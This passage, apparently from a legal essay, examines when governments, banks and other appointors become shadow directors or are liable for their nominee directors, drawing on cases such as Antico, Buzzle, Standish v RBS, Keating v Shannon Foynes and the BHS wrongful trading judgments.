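Employing the two men did not make the bank liable either. As directors, they owed their duties to the company and had to disregard their employer's wishes. The bank was also not a shadow director, because it had chosen only two of the five directors and the trustee had not alleged that the board was accustomed to following the bank's instructions.

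The Privy Council's reasoning largely settles that the state is not liable for Ali's careless vote on the factory closure, even if it employs her.

The Privy Council did leave exceptions. An appointor remains liable for its own fraud or bad faith, and the bank would have been liable if it had exploited its position as the two men's employer to gain an improper advantage or to harm the trustee. Nobody suggested it had. The minister who telephoned Ali did use the government's position to influence her vote, so the exception is relevant to him. But the judges did not need to define an improper advantage, and it is hard to know whether keeping a factory open for political reasons would be one.

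Dishonest appointors had to pay in *Conticorp*. The compliance consultancy Comsure concludes more generally that shareholders who expect a nominee simply to obey, without regard to the company's interests, risk personal liability for assisting and procuring the nominee's breach of duty.

Stevens (2019), in *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd revisited*, discusses two South African cases that suggest, by contrast, that an employer might be vicariously liable for its nominee, meaning liable without any fault of its own. In one, the Public Investment Corporation, the state-owned manager of public servants' pensions, had appointed an employee to a company's board. Stevens thinks the courts looked too narrowly at the employment relationship. In South Africa a company cannot itself be a director, so a corporate shareholder has to put forward a person, who then serves as a director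 elected by the shareholders.

Part of this argument is weaker in England, where companies have been able to serve as directors, as Paycheck did in *Holland*. But the Privy Council's main reason, that a nominee's duties as a director are separate from their duties as an employee, does not depend on whether companies can be directors.

### How Pioneer became a director of Giant

Giant Resources was a mining company founded by the investment group Ariadne. In December 1987 Ampol, an oil refiner, bought a large block of Ariadne's shares in Giant and was on course to own at least 44 per cent, according to Papers Past's *Ariadne selling its Giant Res. stake*. Pioneer was already taking over Ampol, as NZPA-AAP's *Pioneer offer* reported the following month. Pioneer ended up with 42 per cent of Giant and three nominees on Giant's board.

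Giant had a A$30 million borrowing facility with Standard Chartered Bank. When Giant's cash flow declined, Pioneer provided more money and took security over assets that Giant had not already pledged to the bank, according to Breen and Martelli's *Liability for Insolvent Trading*. Case Judgments' *Standard Chartered Bank v Antico* puts Pioneer's loans at A$91.4 million and adds that Giant did not tell the bank about its existing defaults elsewhere or about Pioneer's security. Giant went into liquidation and the bank recovered nothing, so it sued Pioneer, Ampol's chairman Sir Tristan Antico, and others.

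Justice Hodgson heard the case in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. The claim was for insolvent trading, the Australian counterpart of wrongful trading. Insolvent trading law makes directors personally liable for debts that a company takes on while insolvent. Australian law defined a shadow director in essentially the same words as English law.

Hodgson accepted that owning 42 per cent of the shares and having three nominees on the board did not by themselves make Pioneer a director. On Breen and Martelli's account, he relied mainly on the fact that the people who sat on both boards decided Giant's strategy without considering it separately as directors of Giant.

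The rest of the evidence concerned what Pioneer controlled:

- Giant's own annual report for 1988 said that control of the company had passed from Ariadne to Pioneer.
- Pioneer's board told Pioneer's managers to make sure that Giant produced proper financial reports and gave Pioneer full access to its records, even if that meant changing Giant's management.
- Pioneer decided which financial consultants would advise on saving Giant, and that its own representatives would help to brief them.
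- Pioneer's board repeatedly told its managers to strengthen Giant's management team, and wanted a reconstructed Giant board with a Pioneer director in the chair.

Case Judgments adds that Pioneer required its approval for payments, appointed important financial staff and negotiated deals on Giant's behalf.

Pioneer's 42 per cent shareholding also gave it more power than its size alone would indicate, because the other holdings were much smaller. The next largest shareholders held about 10, 6, 6 and 3 per cent, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Can a company be a shadow director of another company?* (2020). Pioneer could outvote all four together, and would have had a majority at any shareholders' meeting where holders of less than 84 per cent of the shares voted. Similarly, a government with 30 per cent of a widely held company controls the vote whenever turnout is below 60 per cent. Hodgson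 looked for more than the ability to control Giant, and found that Pioneer was willing to exercise control and did so, over both Giant's management and its finances.

### What made the difference

Both shareholders had nominees who were also their employees or executives, and neither had a majority of the shares. The bank's opponent alleged that two directors were negligent, but not that the board habitually obeyed the bank. Standard Chartered had evidence of what Pioneer's board discussed, whom it wanted to run Giant and how it handled the rescue. The results therefore differ partly because of what each claimant alleged and could prove. *Kuwait Asia Bank* does not establish that a shareholder with two nominees on a board of five can never be a shadow director.

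Most of the items on the list of Pioneer's conduct are individually unremarkable. Any large investor wants reliable accounts, and a lender that has advanced A$91.4 million will take an interest in who is managing the money. Several of the instructions also went from Pioneer's board to its own managers, whereas a shadow director of Giant has to influence Giant's directors. The link was the directors who sat on both boards. Pioneer did not need to send instructions to Giant's board, because the people who had decided what Pioneer wanted also sat on that board and did not reconsider those decisions there.

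This part of the case should worry a government most. Suppose a department sets up a committee on a struggling shipbuilder and puts its three board nominees on the committee. The committee decides which yard to close and which contract to bid for. The nominees take those decisions to the shipbuilder's board, and the other directors accept them without anyone asking whether they are good for the shipbuilder. Even if the minister never gave the board an instruction, a claimant could use the committee's minutes as Standard Chartered used the evidence about Pioneer's board.

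In England the claimant would still have to prove that a governing majority of the board habitually complied. *Antico* is also a decision of a single Australian judge, which an English court may find persuasive but does not have to follow.

*ASC v AS Nominees*, an Australian case from the same year, makes it harder for an alleged shadow director to rely on a few examples of the board's independence. The directors sometimes exercised their own discretion, and the alleged shadow director did not control every board decision over the five years in question. The court still found against him because the directors were accustomed to comply as and when he instructed them. Breen and Martelli warn that an adviser could be caught even if the board had good reasons for agreeing with him every time.

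Pioneer was apparently liable for less than the bank's whole loss. According to Case Judgments, Pioneer was liable, together with Giant's directors, for the interest that accrued on the overdraft while Giant was insolvent.

### Apple's conditions for Buzzle

A supplier or lender may have more practical power over a company than a shareholder, because it can stop the company trading. In 2000 six Australian resellers of Apple products merged to form Buzzle. Apple was heavily involved in the merger and advised on its structure and the new company's financial systems, according to William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012). It also supplied stock on credit, secured by a charge over Buzzle's assets. Buzzle was insolvent by November 2000 but kept trading. Apple appointed receivers in March 2001, and Buzzle's liquidators later sued Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, as shadow directors,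 according to Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows*.

Justice White decided in favour of Apple in 2010, and the New South Wales Court of Appeal dismissed the liquidators' appeal in 2011. Bright Law's *Could a lender become a shadow director of a debtor?* explains that by then the Australian definition covered directors accustomed to act on a person's "instructions or wishes". That wording is wider than the UK's "directions or instructions", so in this respect the test Apple faced was harder to escape than the UK's.

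The Court of Appeal held that a person does not become a shadow director merely because a board generally follows their advice. This includes advisers such as banks that have a genuine interest of their own to protect. A board may take a lender's advice to save the company "from the mortgagee's wrath", a phrase of the court's that Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* quotes. That alone does not make the lender a director, because the company still chooses how to survive, even if it gives in because the lender could ruin it.

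Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* describes a broader principle in the case, that when directors decide that following somebody's wishes is in the company's best interests, the decision is theirs. This would be a very useful defence for a government. A board could discuss what a minister's request would do for the company, accept it and record its reasons, and the decision would still be the board's.

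In England a government could not safely rely on this principle, because of *Deverell*. If it sets terms for its money, it can still argue, as English lenders do, that it was offering a bargain, but a minister who offers the company nothing and expects to be heeded cannot argue this.

### What the court decided in Standish v RBS

The dispute over Bowlplex, a family company with 16 bowling sites, is the clearest English example of hard terms from a funder. Tracy Standish, its managing director, owned 55 per cent of the company, and most of the other shareholders were relatives. In 2009 the company signed a £16.5 million loan agreement with NatWest, part of the RBS group. Bowlplex broke a financial covenant in April 2010, and the bank moved its account to the Global Restructuring Group, RBS's unit for customers in difficulty. A skilled person's review for the Financial Conduct Authority later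 strongly criticised the unit's conduct towards small and medium-sized businesses.

In *Standish & Ors v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc & Anor* (Chief Master Marsh, 2018), the family complained that RBS had used the company's difficulties to take their shares. The court assumed that the family's version of events was true because the bank wanted the case struck out before trial. According to the judgment, Kamaldeep Sondhi, who worked for an RBS subsidiary called West Register, began attending meetings in August 2010 and said that West Register wanted 80 per cent of the company. The first restructuring, in July 2011, gave West Register just over a third of the shares and the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Sondhi took that role.

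The second restructuring, in spring 2012, wrote off £4.45 million of debt and raised West Register's stake to 60 per cent. An employee scheme received 20 per cent, and the family and its associates, who had originally owned the whole company, kept the other 20 per cent. In May the company dismissed Standish. When a buyer acquired Bowlplex in 2015, West Register received about £13.6 million and the family about £4.4 million. The family claimed £17.7 million.

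They alleged that Sondhi had gone far beyond observing by adding items to the board's agenda, insisting that the company choose a turnaround consultant from the bank's shortlist and make the consultant chairman, and then telling the new chairman to dismiss Standish. The bank accepted, for the purposes of its application, that this was enough to make Sondhi a shadow director. The court assumed that Sondhi and West Register were shadow directors, and the family still lost. It is therefore wrong to cite *Standish* as holding that a demanding lender was not a shadow director.

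In *Standish & Ors v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc & Anor*, Mr Justice Trower (2019) dismissed the family's appeal because the instructions they relied on were not sufficiently connected to the harm they complained of. He held that a shadow director's duties come from the instructions he gives and extend only as far as those instructions. The family had not alleged that Sondhi instructed the board to accept the second restructuring, or explained how appointing a chairman had caused the company to accept it. The instruction to dismiss Standish could not have caused the restructuring, which was already complete.

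The family's account of the pressure weakened their case. They had said that the company and its shareholders had "no choice" but to accept the bank's terms. Trower thought this was inconsistent with the claim that the board had acted on instructions, because it meant the company had agreed out of commercial necessity. Marsh had said that the company and the family had agreed to both restructurings of their own free will. That sounds harsh when the alternative was losing the bank's support, but under the law on shadow directors a desperate company can still make its own decisions, and nobody had claimed that the agreements were invalid for duress.

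The family needed an indirect claim because shareholders generally cannot sue for a fall in the value of their shares that merely reflects the company's own loss. The family therefore alleged a conspiracy to injure them by unlawful means, namely the breach of a shadow director's duties. The rule on shareholders' claims would not have stopped a liquidator suing in Bowlplex's name, but he would still have had to connect an instruction with a loss.

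### When a government attaches conditions to money

These cases give a government considerable freedom to set terms. Suppose it offers an aircraft-parts maker a £200 million loan in return for monthly cash forecasts, a veto over dividends and the closure of one plant within a year. The company has no other lender and its directors dislike the closure, but they examine the offer, conclude that insolvency would be worse and sign. On the approach in *Standish*, they have accepted a hard bargain, and the government has influenced a major decision without necessarily directing it.

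The position changes if an official then starts attending board meetings as an observer. He tells the directors which finance director to hire and, a few months later, to sell the research division to a particular buyer at a low price. They agree each time, although the loan agreement gives the government no say over either matter. These are now instructions about how to run the company, and over time they could make the state a shadow director. If the company sues over the sale, it can point to an instruction that led directly to its loss.

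Giving the official an observer's seat rather than a director's would not protect the government, since Sondhi was only an observer. Not everything mentioned in a funding agreement necessarily counts as a bargain, either. West Register had a right under the first restructuring to appoint a chairman, but the family still relied on the appointment as evidence of shadow directorship. Because of the bank's concession, the court did not have to decide whether using such a right amounts to giving an instruction.

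Governments also attach conditions that have little to do with repayment. Apple wanted payment for its stock, and courts readily understand why a creditor would protect its security. A state may lend £200 million so that a company will keep 3,000 people employed in a marginal constituency or stop selling to a hostile country. The company can refuse those terms as freely as it can refuse a higher interest rate, which is a good reason to treat them as a bargain too. But neither *Buzzle* nor *Standish* involved a funder with such aims, and the argument that a lender is only protecting its own interests is weaker when the interest is a public policy and the loan would be repaid whether or not the company met the condition.

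## What a nominee may do with an instruction, the Shannon Foynes Port case

A director who receives an instruction from a government must decide how to respond, whether or not the instruction also exposes the government to a claim. In *Keating v Shannon Foynes Port Company* (2022), a case before the Irish High Court, a whole board faced that decision. The evidence was unusually clear because the directors admitted that they thought one course was best for the company and took the other only because the government wanted it.

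### Seven years of unpaid bonuses

Shannon Foynes Port Company, which runs ports on the Shannon estuary in the west of Ireland, is an ordinary company under the Companies Act 2014. Its shareholders were two government ministers. Pat Keating became its permanent chief executive in 2008. Arthur Cox's *Directors' Duties* (2022) reports that his contract let the board's remuneration committee award him a bonus of up to 35 per cent of his salary if he met his targets. According to The Irish Times' *Foynes port ordered to pay CEO almost €300,000 in performance-related pay* (2022), his basic pay was €117,500, and he complained that other senior managers, including the financial controller, earned significantly more.

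After the 2008 financial crisis, the Irish government took the position that state-owned companies should not pay their chief executives bonuses. Shannon Foynes Port Company learned of this through letters and from the Minister for Transport's representative on its remuneration committee (McKenna, McMenamin and Hargaden, 2022, *Directors' Duties and Semi-States*). For each year from 2010 to 2016, the committee decided that the chief executive, Keating, had earned a bonus, and the board refused to pay it. The board's chair said it would be "unconscionable" even to contemplate contravening a ministerial directive (McCaffrey, Darmody and Flanagan, 2023, *Corporate Governance Update*).

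Keating sued the company, which argued that it had been obliged to do what the minister wanted. The Harbours Act 1996 gave this argument some support. Under section 37(2), a port company setting its chief executive's pay must "have regard to" government policy. It must also comply with any directive on the subject from the minister, who needs the Minister for Finance's consent to give one.

### What Mr Justice Sanfey decided

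Mr Justice Mark Sanfey gave judgment for Keating on 2 September 2022, the date given in Casemine's *Directors' Fiduciary Duty Overrides Government Policy*. He went through the correspondence to see whether a minister had ever issued the directive that the chair was afraid of contravening, and found that none had. The letters stated the government's wishes strongly and made clear that ministers expected the board to comply, but their wording did not amount to a directive.

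However, Sanfey found that the government did have a policy, and that it had existed since at least February 2011. He was willing to call any position a policy if the government consistently advocated it for a given set of circumstances. The board therefore had to have regard to the policy.

The remaining question was how much weight the directors could give the policy. Sanfey took from English cases the rule that an employer must exercise a discretion over bonuses in good faith, and not irrationally or capriciously. He relied more on the directors' duty under Irish law to act in good faith in what they believe to be the company's interests. They may consider the interests of the shareholder who appointed them, but they owe the duty only to the company. On Arthur Cox's reading, government policy was one factor in deciding what was best for the company. The port's directors had already decided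 that paying Keating was best, but did not pay him. Sanfey held that "unquestioning adherence to the wishes of the shareholders" was not a valid use of their discretion, and that they had breached their duty to the company.

Sanfey also considered the policy's purpose. According to A&L Goodbody's *High Court orders company to pay unpaid bonuses to its CEO*, ministers had designed it to help the nation and its economy through a crisis, not to suit this company's circumstances. The State had chosen to run the port through an ordinary company, which had become very profitable and had paid the State dividends since 2015. He reasoned that the State therefore had to accept the duties that company law places on directors.

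None of this was enough for Keating to win, because a company's employee cannot enforce duties that the directors owe to the company. Sanfey ruled for him on the employment contract, which required a decision about the bonus. If the directors had made that decision properly they would have paid, so their failure to do so put the company in breach of contract. He ordered the company to pay €297,863. Some press reports give €373,339, the amount in Shannon Foynes Port Company's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), which includes interest.

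No appeal appears to have followed. The company's accounts show legal costs for the case of about €238,000 in 2021 and 2022, and The Irish Times' *Foynes port company incurs legal costs of €357,000* (2024) reports the rest, for 2023. The total is almost exactly twice the unpaid bonuses. The ruling encouraged a former chief executive of Dublin Port to sue over his own bonuses, and the port company paid him €415,000 in a settlement, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin Port Company pays unpaid bonuses to former chief executive* (2024).

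The company paid, although the directors had owed the duty to it. The court did not order the ministers or the directors to pay anything. As the company's owner, the State bore the cost indirectly. If private investors had held half the shares, they would have borne half the cost of a public pay policy.

An English court does not have to follow *Keating* and might have seen the directors' conduct differently, because the State's consent as owner might have excused a breach of duty. That consent would not have released the company from its contract with Keating. The port's directors had also supplied the evidence against themselves. McKenna and colleagues point out that a state company may depend on ministers for funding or approvals. A board would have had a much better defence if it had honestly concluded that a quarrel with its owner would harm the company more than an aggrieved chief executive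 would, because it would have been considering the company's interests.

### Section 173 and its two exceptions

In the UK, the duty of independent judgment in section 173 does not stop a director from listening to a minister, or from agreeing with one. The section goes on to say that a director does not breach this duty by acting:

- in accordance with an agreement, duly entered into by the company, that restricts how its directors can use their discretion in future; or
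- in a way that the company's constitution authorises.

The exception for agreements helps a government that has negotiated terms with the company itself. If a company borrows from the state and promises to keep a plant open for three years, its directors can honour the promise without breaching section 173. A nominee who privately promises a minister to vote as instructed is not protected, because the company has not agreed to anything.

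### What a nominee may weigh

*Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer*, which the House of Lords decided in 1958 and which was reported in 1959, shows how badly a nominee's position can go wrong. In 1946 the society wanted to enter the rayon trade, which was then under government licensing, and needed the expertise of Dr Meyer and Mr Lucas, so it formed a company with them. The society held 4,000 of the company's 7,900 shares and put three of its own directors on the five-member board. Meyer and Lucas held the other shares and managed the business.

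The company did well, and in 1951 the society tried to buy some of the two men's shares for £1 each, though the company's auditors valued them at just over £6. The men refused, and once licensing ended in 1952 the society no longer needed them. It sent cloth from its mill to its own new department and offered it to the company only at uncompetitive prices. The three nominees knew what the society was doing and said nothing to Meyer and Lucas while the company's business dried up.

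Lord Denning saw no difficulty while the society and the company wanted the same things. Once their interests diverged, the three nominees were in "an impossible position", because they owed duties to both. They had probably believed that, as nominees, they should put the society first, and "in this they were wrong". The society's counsel argued that they had merely done nothing, and that a protest would have been useless because they were a minority on the society's own board. Denning answered that nobody could know, since they had never protested, and that directors can mistreat the other shareholders by failing to defend the company when they ought to.

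The House of Lords upheld an order that the society buy the two men's shares at £3 15s each, £14,625 in total. Viscount Simonds put part of the responsibility on the appointor, saying that a parent company should avoid forcing its nominees to choose between disregarding its instructions and betraying the minority shareholders. The same advice suits a government that owns a company with private investors.

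*Hawkes v Cuddy*, the 2009 case about a Welsh rugby dispute, leaves a nominee some room to consider the appointor's interests. A government's nominee may tell the board what the government wants, and may count the government's goodwill as an advantage if it benefits the company. Cripps' *Nominee directors* warns that a nominee who simply votes as instructed still risks a claim, and that the judgment may not help nominees much in practice.

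The Court of Appeal also took a broad view of its powers under section 996 of the 2006 Act, which lets a court grant a remedy when a company has been run in a way that unfairly prejudices a shareholder. Corporate Law and Governance reports that the court rejected arguments that a judge may consider only the shareholders' interests and grant only the remedy the claimant asked for. Section 996 is the modern version of the power used in *Meyer*, so a government whose nominees sacrifice a company to public policy must consider the other shareholders as well as the company.

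### An instruction to vote for a bad contract

Suppose a government owns 40 per cent of a company that makes batteries for buses, and has chosen one of its seven directors, a civil servant called Clark. The transport department wants to buy 10,000 batteries at £9,000 each. They cost £10,000 each to make, so the company would lose £10 million. Three of the other directors favour the contract because they expect larger and more profitable orders to follow, and three oppose it. Clark knows from her work in government that the department has no plans for further orders. The minister tells her to vote in favour. Many companies use standard articles that generally stop directors voting on contracts in which they have an interest, but assume this company's articles allow Clark to vote despite her job.

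If Clark complies, the contract passes by four votes to three. She breaches section 172, because she does not believe that the contract is good for the company, and section 173, because she lets the minister decide for her. The instruction is no defence. Because her vote is decisive, the company can more easily connect her breach with the £10 million. If she had honestly expected the contract to pay off in the end, she could have voted for it without breaching either section, even though the minister had asked her to.

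If Clark refuses, the contract fails by four votes to three, and she has done what company law requires. She may be in trouble as a civil servant, but that does not change her duties to the company. The government can remove her from the board if the articles allow it. Otherwise it needs a majority of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, which a 40 per cent holding does not guarantee. Clark should have the minutes record her reasons.

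If Clark abstains, the vote is tied at three to three. The standard articles give the chair a casting vote, so the contract passes if the chair supports it. Abstaining can be proper for a director who works for the customer, provided she has disclosed the conflict and the other directors have the information they need to decide. Clark's colleagues lack that information, because three of them are counting on orders that she knows will not come. If she says nothing, her position is uncomfortably close to that of the nominees in *Meyer*.

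A director can be liable for inactivity even when she has no plan of her own. CMS's *Directors' fiduciary duties* describes *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), in which two inactive directors failed to stop a third from misappropriating the company's money. Clark may not be free to reveal what the department has told her in confidence. She could ask the department for permission, and in the meantime urge the board not to sign until it has any promise of further orders in writing.

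Resigning takes Clark out of the conflict, but it does not excuse anything she has already done. It also may not help the company much. The remaining six directors would still be evenly divided, and if the articles let the government choose her successor, it can choose someone more compliant. CMS treats resignation as a last step, after a director has challenged the decision and had her disagreement recorded. That seems right here, because if Clark leaves instead of objecting, a contract she could have stopped might go through.

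### Articles that let the state direct the board

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a power of direction into the company's articles of association, the main part of its constitution. The standard articles let shareholders order the board to take a particular step if they pass a special resolution, which needs 75 per cent of the votes cast, so a government that owns the whole company can give such an order alone. A government with 40 per cent usually needs other shareholders' votes, but it could make its investment conditional on new articles that let it direct the board on certain subjects, such as sales to foreign buyers.

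If the battery company's articles allowed the government to order the contract, and it did so, Clark and her colleagues would have to sign, because section 171 requires directors to obey the constitution. Signing would not breach section 173. The Act does not say how section 172 applies to such an order. The better view is probably that the directors cannot be at fault for signing, since that decision is no longer theirs, but that section 172 still governs whatever the order leaves to them. If the order fixed the price but not the delivery dates, they would have to negotiate dates that suited the company.

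The government would have to use the power properly. A phone call from the minister to Clark would not be an order to the board, just as letters about pay policy were not a directive in *Keating*. The Irish ministers could have given a directive with the Minister for Finance's consent, and the board would then have had to obey. Arthur Cox advises boards that expect such a directive to tell the minister beforehand if they think it will harm the company, then to check that the minister has formally given it and minute that they are acting on it. The same precautions make sense for directors who receive an order under the articles.

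A government might prefer a narrower clause that merely allows its nominee to follow its instructions. This would answer a complaint under section 173, but it would not require the company to do anything. Section 172 contains no matching exception, so Clark would still need to believe in good faith that the contract was good for the company. The articles also could not excuse her from liability for a breach of duty, because section 232 makes such a clause void.

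Under either kind of clause, directors still have to act with reasonable care, declare their interests in the company's transactions and refuse benefits from outsiders. They must not obey an order to break the law. Near insolvency, creditors' interests limit what the shareholders can authorise. The other shareholders could still complain of unfair prejudice, although they would have a weaker case if they had accepted the articles when the government invested. A government that used its power often would also give claimants evidence that the board was accustomed to act on its directions.

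## What liability costs and whether it reaches the Crown

The largest claims against directors tend to follow a company's collapse, when creditors have lost money and a liquidator can sue to recover some of it. On 11 March 2015 Dominic Chappell's company, Retail Acquisitions Ltd, bought the department store group BHS for £1. The group went into administration on 25 April 2016 with debts of more than £1 billion, and about 11,000 people lost their jobs. Its liquidators sued Chappell and two fellow directors, Lennart Henningson and Dominic Chandler. In *Wright v Chappell*, Mr Justice Leech (2024) decided the claims against Henningson and Chandler after a trial and dealt with Chappell separately. No government had directed BHS, but shadow directors can also be sued for wrongful trading, so the awards give an idea of what a state might owe.

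### Section 214, step by step

Section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court make a director contribute to a failed company's assets. It works as follows:

1. The company must have gone into insolvent liquidation, which means that its assets do not cover its debts, its other liabilities and the cost of winding it up.
2. At some time before the winding up began, the defendant must have known, or should have concluded, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration.
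3. The defendant must have been a director at that time. Subsection (7) expressly includes shadow directors.
4. The defendant has a defence if, from then on, they took "every step" they ought to have taken to minimise the potential loss to creditors.
5. Without that defence, the court may order whatever contribution it "thinks proper", which can be nothing.

The defendant should have concluded what a reasonably diligent person would have concluded, if that person had the skill expected of someone doing the defendant's job and any extra skill the defendant actually has. A department that employs restructuring specialists and receives the company's cash forecasts every week would struggle to argue that it did not see the failure coming.

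Directors may lawfully keep an insolvent company trading if they have a rational basis for thinking it can recover. *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, by the barristers Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson, reports Leech's view that liquidators face a very high bar, because they must show that the directors knew or should have known that insolvent liquidation or administration was inevitable. He asked whether there was "light at the end of the tunnel". Directors cannot rely on blind optimism or leave the question to their professional advisers.

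A minister's written promise to cover a company's losses until it finds a buyer gives the directors a good reason to carry on. But courts apply the test to each director individually. Suppose the minister decides in March to withdraw the money and does not tell the board until June. If the state is a shadow director, its liability could start in March, three months before that of the directors it was instructing.

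The "every step" defence is hard to use because the defendant has to prove it, and hoping that further trading would reduce the total deficit is not enough. Directors must also consider individual creditors. If a company pays its old suppliers by running up debts to new ones, the total deficit may not change, but the new suppliers have taken over the loss. A shadow director may only be able to protect creditors by giving the board another instruction, such as to stop ordering goods. That instruction would help its defence, but would also be further evidence that it was a shadow director.

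### The six dates in the BHS case

The liquidators chose six dates on which they said the directors should have known that BHS could not survive. For each date, the accountants on both sides agreed how much the group's net deficiency (its liabilities minus its assets) grew from then until the group entered administration.

| Date in 2015 | Later increase in the deficiency | Wrongful trading? | Breach of the duty to consider creditors? |
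|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | £70.1m | No | No |
| 6 May | £103.7m | No | No |
| 26 June | £133.5m | No | Yes |
| 13 July | £118.5m | No | No |
| 26 August | £58m | No | No |
| 8 September | £45.5m | Yes | Yes, as an alternative |

The figures rise and then fall mainly because the value of the group's pension deficit kept changing. Excluding pensions, the increase was £140.1 million from 17 April and £76.5 million from 8 September.

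By the summer BHS could not get ordinary commercial loans and was selling property and borrowing at very high cost to stay open. The loan it took in June came with a £2 million arrangement fee for Chappell's company and a secret £300,000 commission for Henningson. Leech nevertheless dismissed the wrongful trading claim for June because the group still had a turnaround plan that might have worked. He held that Henningson and Chandler should have realised by 8 September, when the board took another expensive loan, that insolvency was inevitable.

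The judge deducted from the £45.5 million the £3.5 million that another director, Keith Smith, had paid to settle, leaving £42 million. He put half of the responsibility on Chappell, 15 per cent each on Henningson and Chandler, and 10 per cent each on Smith and the chief executive. He ordered Henningson and Chandler to pay £6.5 million each, roughly in line with those shares. Their liability was several, so neither had to pay the other's share. In June 2024 he ordered Chappell to pay £21.5 million for wrongful trading.

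Chandler had been the group's general counsel. Leech found that Chandler had acted honestly, and accepted that he had net assets of about £467,000 and that the order could ruin him. Neither the risk of ruin nor the possibility that the directors' insurance might not be enough persuaded Leech to reduce the order. He reasoned that directors who take risks could otherwise escape liability by having no insurance and no assets.

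### The duty to consider creditors

The breach of duty in the last column of the table comes from the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *BTI v Sequana*. The law firm RPC's *BHS directors ordered to pay over £100m in respect of trading misfeasance* explains that the decision confirmed that the duty in section 172 extends to creditors' interests once the directors know, or should know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Because "probable" is a lower threshold than the "inevitable" of wrongful trading, this duty can arise months earlier.

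Leech found that by late June the directors should have treated the creditors' interests as paramount, and that if they had, they would have put BHS into administration at once. They therefore breached their duty by continuing to trade, even though this was not yet wrongful trading.

Once the duty to consider creditors arises, shareholders cannot authorise or ratify a breach of it, even unanimously. Mondaq's *Yodel v Corlett* reports that the High Court applied this rule in a dispute over the delivery company Yodel, where a director had issued rights to buy shares without considering creditors. A government's consent as sole owner therefore cannot protect its nominees when a company is failing.

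*Sequana* had not explained how to calculate compensation. In a second judgment in August 2024, *Anthony John Wright and Geoffrey Paul Rowley v Dominic Joseph Andrew Chappell*, Leech assessed compensation for continuing to trade after June. Gatehouse Chambers' *BHS directors liable for trading misfeasance* (2024) reports that he again started from the increase in the deficiency, but left out the growth in the pension shortfall because the breaches had not caused it. Chappell and Henningson were jointly and severally liable for the resulting £110.23 million, so the liquidators could claim the whole sum from either man. Chandler had settled. Henningson also owed about £4 million over particular payments, including the secret commission.

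The award is controversial. Alexander and colleagues point out that liquidators can now use the duty to creditors to claim from an earlier date, and perhaps for a much larger sum, than section 214 allows. Some lawyers may think this unfair, since Parliament had already decided when directors should pay for trading on too long. A commentary published by Mondaq (2024) also questioned whether the outcome is compatible with encouraging company rescues. Leech did not accept that he was undermining section 214. Gatehouse Chambers thought an appeal was possible, but none seems to have been reported. The decision is still that of a single judge, and only Henningson's lawyers argued against the liquidators at the second hearing.

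The liquidators brought this claim under section 212, which does not cover shadow directors, as HMRC knew when it sued Mr Holland. But section 212 only provides a procedure for enforcing existing duties, so a liquidator could sue a shadow director in the company's name. On Mr Justice Trower's approach in *Standish*, a shadow director would owe duties only on matters where it gave instructions. A state would therefore be at risk if it told the board to take the June loan, but would have a good defence if it had never mentioned the loan.

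A de facto director has less scope to dispute liability. The High Court held a formally appointed director and a de facto director of SJ Pay personally liable after they diverted more than £12.2 million from the company, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Court holds directors liable for £12.2m diversion of company funds* (2026).

### What a state might pay

Suppose a train manufacturer has a deficiency of £200 million on 1 March, when it should stop trading. It carries on because the transport secretary, whose instructions the board habitually follows, wants no job losses before an election. It goes into liquidation on 1 December with a deficiency of £260 million.

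The loss in issue under section 214 is £60 million. The other £200 million had already gone by March, and a defendant does not have to pay it merely for trading on too long. If the appointed directors' insurer pays £6 million to settle, £54 million remains. A court that gave the state half of the responsibility, as Leech did with Chappell, might order it to pay £27 million. If the court instead made all the defendants jointly and severally liable, the liquidator could collect the full £54 million from the state. He probably would, because the state is the defendant most certain to have the money.

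Suppose that insolvent liquidation had already become probable the previous September, when the deficiency was £170 million, and that the minister had told the board to take out a ruinous loan instead of closing. The claim for breach of duty would start from the £90 million increase in the deficiency since then. If £10 million of that increase came from the pension scheme and was unrelated to the loan, the figure would fall to £80 million.

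The state may also be one of the manufacturer's creditors. Any contribution it pays under section 214 goes into a pool for the creditors, so a state that is owed a quarter of the unsecured debts might get about a quarter of its contribution back. Section 215 lets the court prevent this by ranking the debts the manufacturer owes the state behind all its other debts.

A government might argue that later events, such as a new tariff on steel, caused part of the loss. In the 2025 case *Mitchell v Al Jaber*, the Supreme Court held that someone in breach of fiduciary duty cannot rely on every later event to reduce compensation, as XXIV Old Buildings' *Mitchell v Sheikh Mohamed Bin Issa Al Jaber* explains. Defendants cannot rely on an event they helped bring about unless they give a clear and convincing explanation. This could be a problem for a government if it imposed the tariff itself.

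### Disqualification and compensation orders

A director can also lose the right to run companies. Under section 6 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must disqualify a director of an insolvent company whose conduct makes them unfit to manage one, as the law firm Myerson's *An Introduction To Director Disqualification Proceedings* explains. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, usually brings the case on behalf of the Secretary of State. The ban lasts two to 15 years, during which the person needs a court's permission to be a director or take any part, even indirectly, in managing a company.

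Since 2015 the Secretary of State has also been able to ask for a compensation order, which makes a disqualified person pay for losses their conduct caused to creditors of an insolvent company.

*Deverell* was a disqualification case, so the disqualification rules clearly apply to shadow directors, but they are poorly suited to governments. The Secretary of State would be asking a court to disqualify a colleague or another department. A Treasury under a disqualification order would need a court's permission to take part in managing any of the companies it owns. An individual nominee is a much more plausible target.

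### Whom a claim would name

The train manufacturer's liquidator would have several possible defendants, the most obvious being the transport department. On the reasoning in *Hydrodam*, a minister who gives instructions as a minister acts for the government. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a civil claim against the Crown names the department concerned, or the Attorney General if no department is suitable.

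The minister is less likely to be sued personally, unless he was pursuing a private purpose. An official who only passed on the minister's decision is even less likely to be sued, because the board was following the minister.

A government nominee on the board is easier to sue than an alleged shadow director. The nominee is a de jure director, so the liquidator does not have to prove that the board was accustomed to act on anyone's instructions. If a department has indemnified the nominee, as with UKGI's nominees, the state may still end up paying.

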